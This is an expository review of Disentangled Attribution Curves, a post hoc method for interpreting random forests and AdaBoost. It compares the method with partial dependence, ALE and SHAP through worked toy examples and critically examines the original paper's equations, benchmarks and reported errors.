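# Disentangled Attribution Curves: a method for interpreting random forests and boosted trees

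## Tree ensembles and the difficulty of showing what a feature does

Disentangled Attribution Curves (DAC) is a method for interpreting tree ensembles, which are machine-learning models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Given a trained ensemble and its training data, DAC draws a curve that shows how the importance of one input, or "feature", changes with the feature's value. For two features together, it draws a heat map. DAC is a post hoc method, meaning that it extracts information from a trained model without changing it.

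Summer Devlin, Chandan Singh, W. James Murdoch and Bin Yu, all at UC Berkeley, introduced disentangled attribution curves (DAC) in *Disentangled Attribution Curves for Interpreting Random Forests and Boosted Trees* (2019). They posted the paper to arXiv on 18 May 2019 and have not revised it there. The bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, and a publication list on Singh's website, which runs to 2020, gives no journal or conference for it. Devlin was an undergraduate at the time. Murdoch thanks Devlin among other undergraduate mentees in the doctoral dissertation *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (2019), and Singh does much the same in *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (2022), also a dissertation. Neither dissertation has a chapter on DAC. Singh and Devlin wrote the public code, which has 27 stars and no commits in the most recent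 year on record, according to the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms. So DAC is a small project from a well-known group, and almost all the evidence for it comes from its own authors.

### Trees, forests and AdaBoost

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a sequence of yes-or-no rules. Suppose we train a small tree on ten hours of bike-rental records to predict how many bikes people rent in an hour. The first rule tests whether the temperature is above 15 °C, and the second tests whether the hour falls in the commuting rush. Each path through the rules ends in a leaf, which predicts the average label (the true rental count) of the training hours that reach it.

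| | Outside the rush | In the rush |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C or colder | 60 bikes (4 hours) | 160 bikes (1 hour) |
| Above 15 °C | 200 bikes (1 hour) | 400 bikes (4 hours) |

In this toy tree, warm weather adds 140 bikes outside rush hour but 240 during it. The two features therefore interact, which means their joint effect is not just the sum of their separate effects. They are also correlated, since four of the five warm hours are rush hours and only one of the five cold hours is.

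Real trees have many more rules. The training algorithm picks each one by searching for the feature and threshold that best separate high labels from low ones. A single large tree tends to fit noise in its training data, and ensembles are used largely to reduce this problem. In a random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, each tree is trained on a random resample of the data, and the feature for each split is chosen from a random subset of the features. The forest's prediction is the plain average of the trees' predictions (or, for categories, a vote).

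AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, trains its trees one after another. After each tree, it raises the weight of the examples that the tree got wrong, so that the next tree focuses on them. The final prediction gives more weight to the more accurate trees. In the standard two-class version, a tree with weighted error rate ε gets a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.10 for an error rate of 10% and 0.20 for 40%. Gradient boosting is similar, but each new tree corrects the remaining error in the sum of the earlier trees' predictions.

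*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) called tree-based models the most popular non-linear models in use. On its three medical datasets, gradient-boosted trees predicted better than both neural networks and linear models. The paper attributes this to the data being tables in which each column is meaningful by itself, unlike images or text. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) still includes tree ensembles among the standard black-box models. Anyone can follow the four leaves above, but a forest may have hundreds of trees with dozens of leaves each, and no one can work out what it does with temperature by reading its rules.

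### Importance as a single number

The usual remedy is to give each feature a score. Impurity importance (called Gini importance when the labels are categories) adds up how much each split on the feature, in every tree, reduces the spread or mixture of labels. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values among cases that a tree did not train on and measures how much accuracy drops. SHAP scores the features for one prediction at a time. It reveals the features one by one, attributes each change in the expected output to the feature just revealed, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

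For a warm rush hour, the toy tree predicts 400 bikes, 180 above its average prediction of 220. SHAP splits this difference between temperature and rush hour. Adding warmth first raises the expected prediction from 220 to 360, a gain of 140. Adding it after rush hour raises the expected prediction from 352 to 400, a gain of 48. SHAP averages the two gains and attributes 94 bikes to temperature, which leaves 86 for rush hour.

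Devlin and colleagues criticize scores of this kind because a single number hides how a feature's importance varies with its value and mixes the feature's own effect with its interactions. The 94 bikes, for example, include some of the extra 100 bikes that warmth brings during the rush, but we can't tell how many from the score. Lundberg and colleagues concede that ordinary SHAP values mix these effects. They also propose SHAP interaction values, which give a table for each prediction with the features' own effects on the diagonal and the pairwise interactions elsewhere.

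The complaint about hidden variation is fair for impurity and permutation importance, which give one number for the whole dataset. It applies less to SHAP, which gives a separate number for every case. An analyst can plot those numbers against the feature's values to get something close to a curve. Lundberg and colleagues advocate this sort of step, combining many local explanations to describe the whole model.

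### Curves, and what each one averages

Methods that draw curves directly are older than SHAP. The best known is partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. Write *S* for the feature or features of interest, *C* for all the others, and *f* for the trained model. With *n* cases in the data, the partial dependence at a chosen value is

$$\mathrm{PD}_S(x_S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_S,\,x_{i,C})$$

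This means setting *S* to the chosen value in every case, leaving the other features as recorded, and averaging the predictions. In the toy example, setting all ten hours to "warm" gives five predictions of 400 and five of 200, an average of 300. Setting them all to "cold" gives an average of 110. The curve is therefore flat up to 15 °C, jumps by 190 bikes there, and is flat above that.

The response to warmth in any given hour is either 140 or 240 bikes, never the average of 190, and averaging can hide much larger differences. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome falls with a feature X₂ at a slope of −5 when a third feature is negative, and rises at a slope of +5 otherwise. When they fitted boosted trees to the data, the partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat, as if the feature hardly mattered. Their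 alternative, the individual conditional expectation plot, shows the curves that partial dependence averages, one per case, and it revealed both the rising and falling groups. In a random forest trained on Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of homes was almost level, but the individual curves rose in some neighbourhoods and fell in others, apparently depending on how many rooms the homes had.

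Correlated features cause a different problem. Devlin and colleagues object that partial dependence averages over unrealistic combinations of values. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrates how serious the resulting error can be with a single tree of 100 leaves. The data were 200 points scattered tightly around the line x₂ = x₁, with a true outcome of exactly x₁ + x₂². Computing partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2 pairs 0.2 with every recorded x₂, including values near 1. No training point lies near that corner, and the tree's predictions there are much too high, so the curve misses the straight-line effect of x₁. Individual conditional expectation curves also rely on predictions in these empty regions, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, extends the warning to them.

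If the fitted model were exactly x₁ + x₂², partial dependence would recover both effects up to a constant, however strongly the two features were correlated. Partial dependence correctly averages the model's outputs, but some of those outputs are for combinations of feature values that never occur, where a tree has no training data to learn from.

An obvious way out is to average only over cases that do occur. This gives the conditional expectation: the average outcome, or average prediction, among cases that really have the given value of *S*. For predictions,

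$$\mathrm{CE}_S(x_S)=E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

In practice few cases share an exact value, so analysts average over nearby values. In the toy data the average prediction is 360 for the five warm hours and 80 for the five cold hours. The gap of 280 bikes is more than the tree ever adds for warmth. The rest comes from the rush, because most of the warm hours are also rush hours. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where leaving out a variable distorts the coefficient of one that stays in, and considers such plots of little use for isolating a feature's own effect. The gap is still a correct description of the data, because warm hours do average 280 more rentals. The distinction matters for DAC because Devlin and colleagues chose the conditional expectation as the target for their curves in simulations.

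Apley's own proposal is accumulated local effects, or ALE (the DAC paper writes "aggregated"). It cuts the range of the feature into *K* intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, …, z_K. For each case in an interval, it takes the model's prediction with the feature at the interval's upper boundary and subtracts the prediction at the lower boundary, keeping the case's other features fixed. It averages these differences within each interval and then adds the averages up from left to right:

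$$\mathrm{ALE}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\left[f(z_k,x_{i,C})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,C})\right]-c$$

Here N_k is the set of cases in interval *k*, n_k is their number, k(x) is the interval that contains *x*, and *c* is a constant that gives the curve a mean of zero. Each case moves only a short distance, so the model is evaluated only near the data. The effects of the other features cancel out when they do not interact with *S*, because each difference compares a case with itself. On the 100-leaf tree, the ALE curves came close to the true line and the true parabola, where partial dependence and the conditional expectation both failed. ALE also needs only 2*n* evaluations of the model for one feature, whatever the number of intervals. Partial dependence on a grid of *K* values needs *K* × *n*, which is 25 times as many when *K* is 50.

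Devlin and colleagues object that local effects require the analyst to choose a window size and a baseline. The baseline is not much of a problem, because in Apley's definition the starting point z₀ only shifts the whole curve up or down, and the centring constant removes that shift.

The choice of window affects the result. Suppose four of the ten toy hours lie between 12 and 18 °C, and three of those four are rush hours. An interval from 12 to 18 °C then gives a jump of 215 bikes (three differences of 240 and one of 140), while one interval over the whole temperature range gives 190. Analysts mostly choose intervals by convention. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for instance, uses 20 intervals with boundaries at quantiles of the data. Narrow intervals contain few cases, which makes the averages noisy, and *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) reports that the variance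 of ALE estimates is particularly sensitive to sample size. DAC requires a similar choice. Its code has a setting for how many standard deviations from a leaf's mean a case may lie and still count. According to the documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, smaller values make the curve more sensitive and larger values make it smoother.

Devlin and colleagues' remaining reason for a new method is specific to trees. Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation and ALE need only the inputs and outputs of *f*, so they work on any model but don't use its internal structure. In a tree ensemble, that structure is unusually informative. The first rule of the toy tree contains the 15 °C threshold, whereas partial dependence can find it only by trying one temperature after another, and ALE can place it only to within an interval. Each leaf also corresponds to a known group of training cases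 with known labels. The new method is designed to build its curves from these rules and groups.

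## How a curve is computed, from one leaf to the whole ensemble

DAC builds its curves from the leaves up. It computes a value for each leaf, combines the leaves of a tree into one curve, and averages the curves of all the trees. Four made-up training points are enough to follow every step:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a tree splits these points only once, at x₁ = 2.5. Its two leaves predict 0 for the first two points and 10 for the last two. The two features are perfectly correlated, but the tree uses only x₁.

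### The value of a leaf

Devlin and colleagues start from the way an ordinary tree predicts. If *N* rules lead to a leaf *L*, those rules mark out a region R_L, and the leaf's prediction is the average label Y of the training points in that region:

$$R_L=\{x : x_{p_1}\ge c_1,\ \ldots,\ x_{p_N}\ge c_N\}\tag{1}$$

$$\hat{Y}=\underset{i:\,X_i\in R_L}{\operatorname{mean}}\;Y_i\tag{2}$$

Here p_j is the feature that rule *j* tests and c_j is the threshold. Real trees also have rules of the form "less than c", but flipping the sign of the feature turns these into the form above.

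To find what the feature set *S* contributes, DAC ignores every rule about other features. More training points usually qualify once those rules are gone. DAC then drops the points that lie far from the centre of the leaf. For each feature *j* in *S*, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the leaf. The band C_L is the range within *k* standard deviations of the mean:

$$C_L=\{x : |x_j-\mu_{L,j}|\le k\,\sigma_{L,j}\ \text{ for all } j\in S\}\tag{3}$$

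The leaf's DAC value is the average label of the points that pass the remaining rules and also lie in the band:

$$R_{S,L}=\{x\in C_L : x_{p_j}\ge c_j\ \text{ for every rule } j \text{ with } p_j\in S\}\tag{4}$$

$$\hat{Y}_{DAC}(S;L,T)=\underset{i:\,X_i\in R_{S,L}}{\operatorname{mean}}\;Y_i\tag{5}$$

The authors keep *k* at 1 throughout the paper. When a leaf holds a single point, they set σ to 0, which shrinks the band to one value.

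When *S* is x₁ alone, the left leaf's points are at 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a population standard deviation of 0.5. Its band is therefore [1, 2], which includes both points, and its value is 0. The right leaf has the band [3, 4] and the value 10.

With *k* = 1 the bands are fairly narrow. If a feature's values are spread evenly across a leaf, the band covers about 58% of the leaf's range and excludes about 42% of the points. Covering the whole range would take a *k* of about 1.73.

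### From leaves to a tree, and from trees to an ensemble

The band also decides where on the axis a leaf counts. At a value *x*, the tree's curve is a weighted average over the leaves whose bands contain *x*:

$$f_{DAC}(x;S,T)=\frac{\sum_{L:\,x\in C_L}|C_L|\;\hat{Y}_{DAC}(S;L,T)}{\sum_{L:\,x\in C_L}|C_L|}\tag{6}$$

In the example, the curve for x₁ is 0 on [1, 2] and 10 on [3, 4]. It is undefined between 2 and 3, because neither band covers that interval and equation 6 becomes zero divided by zero.

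Bands can also overlap when a tree first splits on some other feature and then splits on *S* at different thresholds in the two branches. Suppose one leaf keeps 30 points and has value 4, while another keeps 10 points and has value 8. Where their bands overlap, the curve is (30 × 4 + 10 × 8) / 40 = 5.

That calculation measures a leaf's size by the number of training points it keeps, as in Algorithm 1, the paper's pseudocode. But Equation 3 defines C_L as a region, whose size would more naturally be its width. If the two bands were 1 and 3 units wide, weighting by width would give 7 instead of 5. The paper's stated reason for the weights is to stop small leaves from having too much influence, which fits the point count better.

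Algorithm 1 gives the same value to leaves that differ only in their rules about features outside *S*, and it counts each leaf separately in the average. A branch that splits many times on those features therefore gets extra weight in the curve for *S*.

The last step averages over the *M* trees:

$$f_{DAC}(x;S)=w_1\,f_{DAC}(x;S,T_1)+\cdots+w_M\,f_{DAC}(x;S,T_M)\tag{7}$$

For a random forest, every weight is 1/*M*. For AdaBoost, each weight is the tree's own weight in the ensemble. All the ensembles in the paper have 50 trees.

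Averaging can fill the gaps in a single tree's curve, because the trees of a random forest are trained on different resamples and so split at different places. If a resample lacks the point at x₁ = 2, any threshold between 1 and 3 separates its labels perfectly. Suppose the tree trained on it splits at 1.8. In the full training data, its right leaf covers the points at 2, 3 and 4, so the band is [2.18, 3.82]. Only the point at 3 lies in that band, so the leaf's value is 10. Suppose a third tree, whose resample lacks the point at 3, splits at 3.2. By the same steps, its left leaf gets the value 0 on [1.18, 2.82].

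| x₁ | Tree split at 2.5 | Tree split at 1.8 | Tree split at 3.2 | Average of the available values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | none | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.9 | none | 10 | none | 10 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 10 | none | 10 |

The three trees together give a curve that steps from 0 to 5 to 10 and has a value everywhere between 1 and 4. This assumes that the average skips trees with no value at *x*, a case Equation 7 doesn't cover. Counting a missing value as zero would give 3.3 at x₁ = 2.9, not 10.

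### Two versions of the band

The equations and the pseudocode give the same curve for x₁ but different curves for x₂, the feature the tree never uses. The curves for x₂ differ because the two methods compute the band's mean and standard deviation from different points.

Algorithm 1, as Devlin and colleagues write it, computes the band from the points that satisfy the rules about *S*. The tree has no rules about x₂, so all four points qualify for both leaves. Their x₂ values have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the band is roughly [1.38, 3.62]. Only the points at 2 and 3 fall inside it. Their labels are 0 and 10, so both leaves get the value 5, and the curve for x₂ is a flat line at 5.

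Read literally, Equation 3 takes the mean and standard deviation from R_L, the full leaf with all its rules. The left leaf holds the points at 1 and 2, so its band for x₂ is [1, 2], where the average label is 0. The right leaf's band is [3, 4], where the average label is 10. On this reading, the curve for x₂ is the same as the curve for x₁, even though changing x₂ never changes the tree's prediction.

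| | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0 on [1, 2], 10 on [3, 4] | 5 on [1.38, 3.62] |
| Equation 3, read literally | 0 on [1, 2], 10 on [3, 4] | 0 on [1, 2], 10 on [3, 4] |

Two of the paper's claims depend on this. One is "missingness", which means that a feature the forest doesn't use gets no importance. Devlin and colleagues call this trivially true of DAC. The other is that when two features are correlated and the model relies on only one of them, DAC gives high importance to that one alone, whereas the conditional expectation gives it to both. Both claims hold in the example under Algorithm 1 and fail under the literal reading of equation 3, so Algorithm 1 is probably what the authors intended. The released code's documentation describes the band as a number of standard deviations from "the mean of the leaf", which fits either version, so it remains unclear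 which one produced the paper's results.

Even under Algorithm 1, a feature with "no importance" has a flat curve at an average label, not at zero. The curve also covers only the middle of the axis. In the example, it has no value at x₂ = 1 or x₂ = 4, where half of the training points lie.

These flat lines affect the curves of features that the ensemble does use. Suppose a forest has two trees, the original one and another that splits only on x₂. The second tree contributes a flat 5 to the curve for x₁ on [1.38, 3.62] and nothing outside it. If the average skips missing values, the curve rises from 0 at x₁ = 1.2 to 2.5 at 1.5, and from 7.5 at 3.5 to 10 at 3.9. Neither tree has a threshold at 1.38 or 3.62, so the curve jumps there only because the second tree's contribution starts and stops at those points.

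A small change to the example also weakens the claim about correlated features. If the last label is 11 instead of 10, the tree can make a second split, at x₂ = 3.5, among the points with x₁ above 2.5. A split on x₁ would do equally well, and a random forest could pick either. With the split on x₂, the tree predicts 0, 10 and 11 in its three leaves, so x₂ can change a prediction by at most 1. But under Algorithm 1, the curve for x₂ starts at 0, steps up to 3.3 and then 5, and reaches 11 at x₂ = 4.

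This happens because the leaf's value is the average label of all the points on one side of the split, regardless of how much the split itself adds to the prediction. DAC reliably ignores a correlated feature only if the model never splits on it. A forest that chooses its splits from random subsets of the features will usually split on both of two strongly correlated features.

### Labels instead of predictions

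In Equation 5, a DAC value is an average of training labels Y, although Devlin and colleagues describe it as the fitted model's average prediction for training points classified using only *S*. The model's rules determine how the points are grouped, but the calculation does not use its leaf values. Doubling the prediction in every leaf would therefore double the model's output but leave the DAC curve unchanged.

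For a single regression tree, the average label and the average prediction are equal over any whole leaf, because the leaf's prediction is its average label. They can differ once the band removes some of the points. For example, a leaf with points at 1, 2 and 3 and labels 0, 6 and 0 predicts 2 for all three, but the band keeps only the middle point, so the DAC value is 6. In a random forest, the two averages can also differ because each tree computes its predictions from its own resample, while Algorithm 1 uses the training data passed to it.

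The gap may be small in a forest that fits its training data closely. It is larger in a model that fits poorly, and an analyst would particularly want to see what such a model has learned, rather than what the data contain. A simple workaround is to pass in the forest's own predictions instead of the labels, which the code accepts as an ordinary array.

### Why "boosted trees" means AdaBoost

The paper's title mentions boosted trees, but AdaBoost is the only boosting algorithm the method covers. The paper justifies equation 7 by saying that it mirrors how an ensemble predicts, which is by averaging its trees. This is right for random forests, approximately right for AdaBoost, and wrong for gradient boosting.

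When AdaBoost predicts a number, the usual version takes a weighted median of the trees' predictions instead of an average. HTW Dresden's *Boosting*, a university course page, describes this method and gives each tree's weight as ln(1/L − 1), where L is the tree's weighted loss. The AdaBoost regressor in scikit-learn, the Python library that Devlin and colleagues used, works the same way. If three equally weighted trees predict 0, 0 and 30, the model predicts 0, whereas the average is 10. The paper's simulations use AdaBoost for regression, so this mismatch between median and average applies to them.

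AdaBoost classifiers have a different problem, because their trees learn from reweighted data and equation 5 counts every point equally. Suppose a leaf holds three points of class 0 with a weight of 0.05 each and one point of class 1 with a weight of 0.4. The tree predicts class 1, since 0.4 is more than class 0's total weight of 0.15, but the DAC value is 0.25, which suggests class 0.

Still, every tree in AdaBoost is trained to predict the label, so an average of labels is somewhat related to the tree's output. In gradient boosting, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains, a new tree is trained to predict the negative gradient of the loss, which for squared error is the earlier trees' remaining error. Suppose those trees predict 11 for a group of points whose labels average 10. The next tree should lower the prediction by 1, so its leaf for these points will hold a value near −1. DAC would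 average the labels in that leaf and record 10. Averaging these label averages over hundreds of trees wouldn't reconstruct the sum of corrections that makes up the model.

An extension to gradient boosting could average the errors that each tree trained on and add up the results, but the paper doesn't define one. This limits the method's use, because gradient boosting is a standard choice for tabular data.

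### Cost and software

Devlin and colleagues state that computing a curve takes O(n·|S|) time and memory per tree, where *n* is the number of training points and |S| is the number of features in the set. Doubling the training data should therefore double both. The total also grows in proportion to the number of trees, but a computer can process the trees in parallel.

The estimate assumes that adding a leaf's value to the grid of plotted points takes constant time, which is reasonable unless the grid is very large. It also assumes that finding the points that obey each leaf's rules takes O(n) time in total over all the leaves. This would be true if DAC used each leaf's full rules, since each point lands in exactly one leaf. But DAC drops the rules about other features, so a point can qualify for many leaves, and the assumption doesn't hold in general. For x₂ in the first example, all four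 points qualify for both leaves.

With 10,000 training points and a tree of 1,000 leaves, an unused feature produces 10 million combinations of point and leaf rather than 10,000. An implementation could avoid most of these combinations by grouping leaves that have identical rules about *S*, but Algorithm 1 processes each leaf separately. The difference is greatest for fully grown trees, which often give good results in random forests, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

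The public code has two main functions. `dac` takes a trained scikit-learn ensemble, the training data and labels, the chosen features, and a list of values for them, and returns a score for each of those values. `dac_plot` computes a whole curve, or a heat map for two features, and lets the user set the range, the step size, the tree weights and the width of the band (*k* in the paper, `C` in the code). For regression, the scores lie between the lowest and highest label. For classification, they are proportions of a chosen class, between 0 and 1.

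The project has seen little upkeep. Its Ecosyste.ms entry, *Disentangled attribution curves (DAC)*, dates the last change to 11 February 2021 and lists 81 commits, 4 forks, no formal releases and a permissive MIT licence. The readme still describes the code as actively maintained, but its badge lists only Python 3.6 to 3.8, so running the code today may require an old Python environment or some repairs.

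## What a single-feature curve measures, and how it was tested

Because a DAC value is an average of training labels, the curve for one feature can include the effect of another feature that tends to rise with it. An example with ten made-up points and two yes-or-no features shows how large that contribution can be.

| Number of points | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
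| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The label is 10·x₁ + 10·x₂. Suppose a tree splits on both features and has four leaves, one per row, so it fits the data exactly. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 then raises the prediction by 10, whatever x₂ is. The features don't interact, but they are correlated, since they agree in eight of the ten points.

To get the DAC value at x₁ = 0, we drop the rules about x₂, which leaves the five points with x₁ = 0. They all have the same x₁, so the band excludes none of them, and their labels average 2. The labels of the other five points average 18.

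| Curve for x₁ | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| Conditional expectation | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| Partial dependence | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Here, DAC's curve for x₁ matches the conditional expectation and overstates the effect of x₁ in the model by 6. The extra 6 comes from x₂, which averages 0.2 among points with x₁ = 0 and 0.8 among the rest. By symmetry, the curve for x₂ is the same, so the two curves together rise by 32, although changing both features moves the prediction by only 20.

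When a forest relies on both of two correlated features, DAC does not separate their effects, so an analyst who sees a steep curve can't tell how much of the slope is due to the feature itself.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, show that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance all credit a feature with the same contribution when a model has no interactions. The ten-point model has none, so all three would give x₁ a contribution of 10. DAC gives 16 because it averages over different cases than they do.

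The better answer is 16 for guessing the label from x₁ alone, because the best guesses are 2 and 18. It is 10 for measuring how the model's prediction changes when x₁ changes and x₂ stays fixed. Friedman considered using the conditional expectation instead of partial dependence, but rejected it because it also picks up associations between the features.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, distinguish between explaining a trained model and using it to learn how the features relate to the true outcome. Some researchers defend the conditional expectation for the second purpose. Liu and colleagues lean towards partial dependence for both, following a causal argument. They concede that when features are correlated, the data alone can't determine the partial dependence of the true outcome, because it involves combinations of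 feature values that never occur.

### Partial dependence by walking down the tree

Friedman also gave a shortcut for computing partial dependence in a tree. At a split on *S*, it follows the branch that fits the chosen value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training points. Like DAC, it applies only the rules about *S*, but it averages the leaf predictions, while DAC averages the labels of the points that satisfy those rules.

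The shortcut is widely used. It is scikit-learn's default for tree models that support it, according to the library's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) bases TreeSHAP, a fast way of computing SHAP values, on the same traversal, which it describes as an estimate of the conditional expectation.

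In the ten-point example, the result depends on the order of the splits, even though both orders give identical predictions. If the tree splits on x₁ first, the traversal gives 2 and 18, which match the conditional expectation. If it splits on x₂ first, the traversal gives 5 and 15, which match the partial dependence. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) argues that the TreeSHAP procedure does not compute the conditional expectation accurately. Liu and colleagues prove that its results can also differ from the SHAP values based on partial dependence, even with unlimited data. They are concerned that an explanation of a model's behaviour can depend on the model's internal layout.

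DAC gives 2 and 18 for either order of splits in the four-leaf tree, but it can still have this problem. About 35% of a forest's resamples would lack the point at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. In such a resample, every point with x₂ = 1 has a label of 20, so a tree that splits on x₂ first stops there and splits on x₁ only among the other points. Because the leaf for x₂ = 1 has no rule about x₁, Algorithm 1 gives it the average label of all ten points, which is 10, and counts it at both values of x₁.

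The tree's DAC curve for x₁ then runs from 7.3 to 12.7. A tree that split on x₁ first, and then on x₂ on both sides, could make the same predictions and have a curve from 2 to 18. The drawback of using a forest's internal structure is that two models with identical behaviour can get quite different curves.

### Error against the conditional expectation

Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed ground truth for what a feature's importance curve should look like, so they use the conditional expectation as a substitute. Their simulations start from ten formulas with various interactions. One formula adds the product of two features to two powers of 2 whose exponents are sums of the other features.

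For each formula, they generated 70,000 training points and 15 million test points. The five features come from a normal distribution centred at zero and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The features are independent in one setting, correlated in a second, and highly correlated in a third. In the third setting, the covariance matrix has two eigenvalues of zero, so the five features vary in only three independent directions.

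The authors trained a forest or an AdaBoost model on each training set and drew a DAC curve and a partial dependence curve for every feature. They then measured the mean squared error between each curve and the conditional expectation in the test set.

| Model and features | DAC error | Partial dependence error |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, independent | 0.776 | 1.037 |
| Forest, correlated | 0.325 | 0.477 |
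| Forest, highly correlated | 0.553 | 1.459 |
| AdaBoost, independent | 1.144 | 13.688 |
| AdaBoost, correlated | 1.301 | 21.300 |
| AdaBoost, highly correlated | 2.569 | 12.895 |

DAC has the lower error in every row, by about 25% for the forest with independent features and by a factor of 12 for AdaBoost with independent features. For correlated features, though, the test favours DAC because it measures error against the conditional expectation, which partial dependence isn't designed to estimate. In the ten-point example, partial dependence would have an error of 9 and DAC an error of 0, and the scores would be reversed if error were measured against partial dependence instead.

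The benchmark is also hard to reconcile with Devlin and colleagues' claim that DAC is superior to the conditional expectation. A curve with zero error in this test would be the conditional expectation, so any real improvement on it would count as error.

The rows for independent features should give a fair comparison, because a model's partial dependence then equals the conditional expectation of its predictions. With 70,000 points, the error of partial dependence should be close to zero, apart from sampling noise and any coarseness in the plotted grid. DAC has no such guarantee, since leaves without a rule about *S* can flatten its curve even when the features are independent. Partial dependence still does worse than DAC, with an error of 13.688 for AdaBoost.

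A likely explanation is that the test used the conditional expectation of the true outcome rather than of the model's predictions. The paper doesn't say which the simulations used, so this is an inference from the numbers. Suppose a boosted model predicts 7 for a group of cases whose labels average 10. Partial dependence gives 7 and DAC gives 10. DAC is off by 3 if the target is the model's prediction, but if the target is the true outcome, partial dependence is off by 3 even though it describes the model correctly.

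The pattern of errors fits this explanation. When features are independent, DAC's errors for the two models are similar, as they should be if DAC mostly averages the same labels in both. The partial dependence error is 13 times as large for AdaBoost as for the forest, as we would expect if AdaBoost fitted the data much worse. Devlin and colleagues warn against comparing rows because models and data distributions differ, but these two rows share the same formulas and feature distribution. A coarse grid could add some error to partial dependence, but it wouldn't obviously add so much more for AdaBoost. The official code repository, *disentangled attribution curves*, includes a simulation script that could help test this explanation if someone gets it running.

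If the target was the true outcome, the comparison omits the most natural baseline, which is to cut the feature's range into bins and average the training labels in each. Fifty bins would hold an average of 1,400 points each. This baseline needs no forest and would probably do at least as well as DAC.

The paper also claims that DAC outperforms "competing methods", but the table compares it only with partial dependence, not with accumulated local effects, which the authors discuss.

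The reported uncertainties don't help in judging these differences. Devlin and colleagues give a standard error for each average. A standard error should be the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by the square root of their number, but all twelve in the table equal the average itself divided by the square root of a plausible sample size. For AdaBoost with independent features, the partial dependence error is 13.688 ± 1.936, and 13.688/√50 is 1.936. A sample size of 50 is plausible here because ten formulas with five features each give 50 curves. Across the table, the implied sample size varies from 39 to 500.

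A standard deviation is unlikely to equal the mean a dozen times in a row by chance, so the code probably divided the wrong quantity. If so, the figures don't measure spread, and DAC's advantage could come from a few curves. This is plausible because formulas with wide ranges tend to dominate an average of raw squared errors, and the ranges here differ greatly. One formula never exceeds 9, while another contains a term that can reach almost 148. The printed list of formulas also has mistakes. One formula uses a sixth feature, though the data have five, and another takes the arccosine of values that can exceed 1, where it is undefined.

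The paper's supplement repeats the comparison on real regression datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. The authors fitted the forests and drew the curves using 10% of each dataset, then computed the conditional expectation on the other 90%. Here they do state that the target was the model's predictions. The average error was 11.843 for DAC and 21.175 for partial dependence.

This is better evidence that DAC approximates the conditional expectation of a model's predictions, because averaging labels gives it no automatic advantage. It isn't evidence that partial dependence misdescribes the models, since features in real data are usually correlated and the two curves then estimate different quantities. The average covers only nine points, while an accompanying scatter plot shows 1,521 and omits a few with errors above a million. The standard errors follow the same pattern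 as before, with the printed 3.948 equal to 11.843/3 after rounding.

### A DAC curve as an extra input to logistic regression

The other quantitative test checks whether a DAC curve is useful for prediction. Logistic regression is easy to interpret because the log-odds of a class change linearly with each feature. It therefore handles a feature badly when, say, only the middle values matter. A DAC curve can add the nonlinear shape that logistic regression lacks.

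Devlin and colleagues took classification datasets from the same collection and kept those on which a random forest beat logistic regression by at least 5%. They trained a forest on 75% of each dataset, picked the feature with the highest Gini importance and computed its DAC curve. They then added a column containing the curve's height at each case's value of that feature. They trained logistic regression on the original features plus the new column and measured its accuracy on the remaining 25%.

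| Dataset | Logistic regression | With DAC column | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| monk3 | 73.4% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| monk1 | 58.3% | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| bupa | 69.0% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| tic-tac-toe | 65.0% | 72.1% | 95.0% |
| car | 65.0% | 69.0% | 97.7% |

Accuracy rose on all ten datasets in the paper's main table, by between 3.9 percentage points (car) and 23 (monk3). The curves were drawn without the test labels, so leaked labels don't explain the gains. On bupa, a liver-disorder dataset with 345 records, the extended logistic regression beat the forest, but only by two patients in a test set of about 87. The paper reports a single random split per dataset.

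In the artificial monk1 dataset, a case is positive if its fifth feature equals 1 or its first two features match. A classifier that knows only whether the fifth feature equals 1 can get at most 75% of all possible cases right. The 71.9% in the table is close to that limit, presumably because the DAC curve was for this feature. The rest of the forest's advantage comes from comparing the first two features, which no single-feature curve can represent. Tic-tac-toe is similar, since a win depends on three squares at once.

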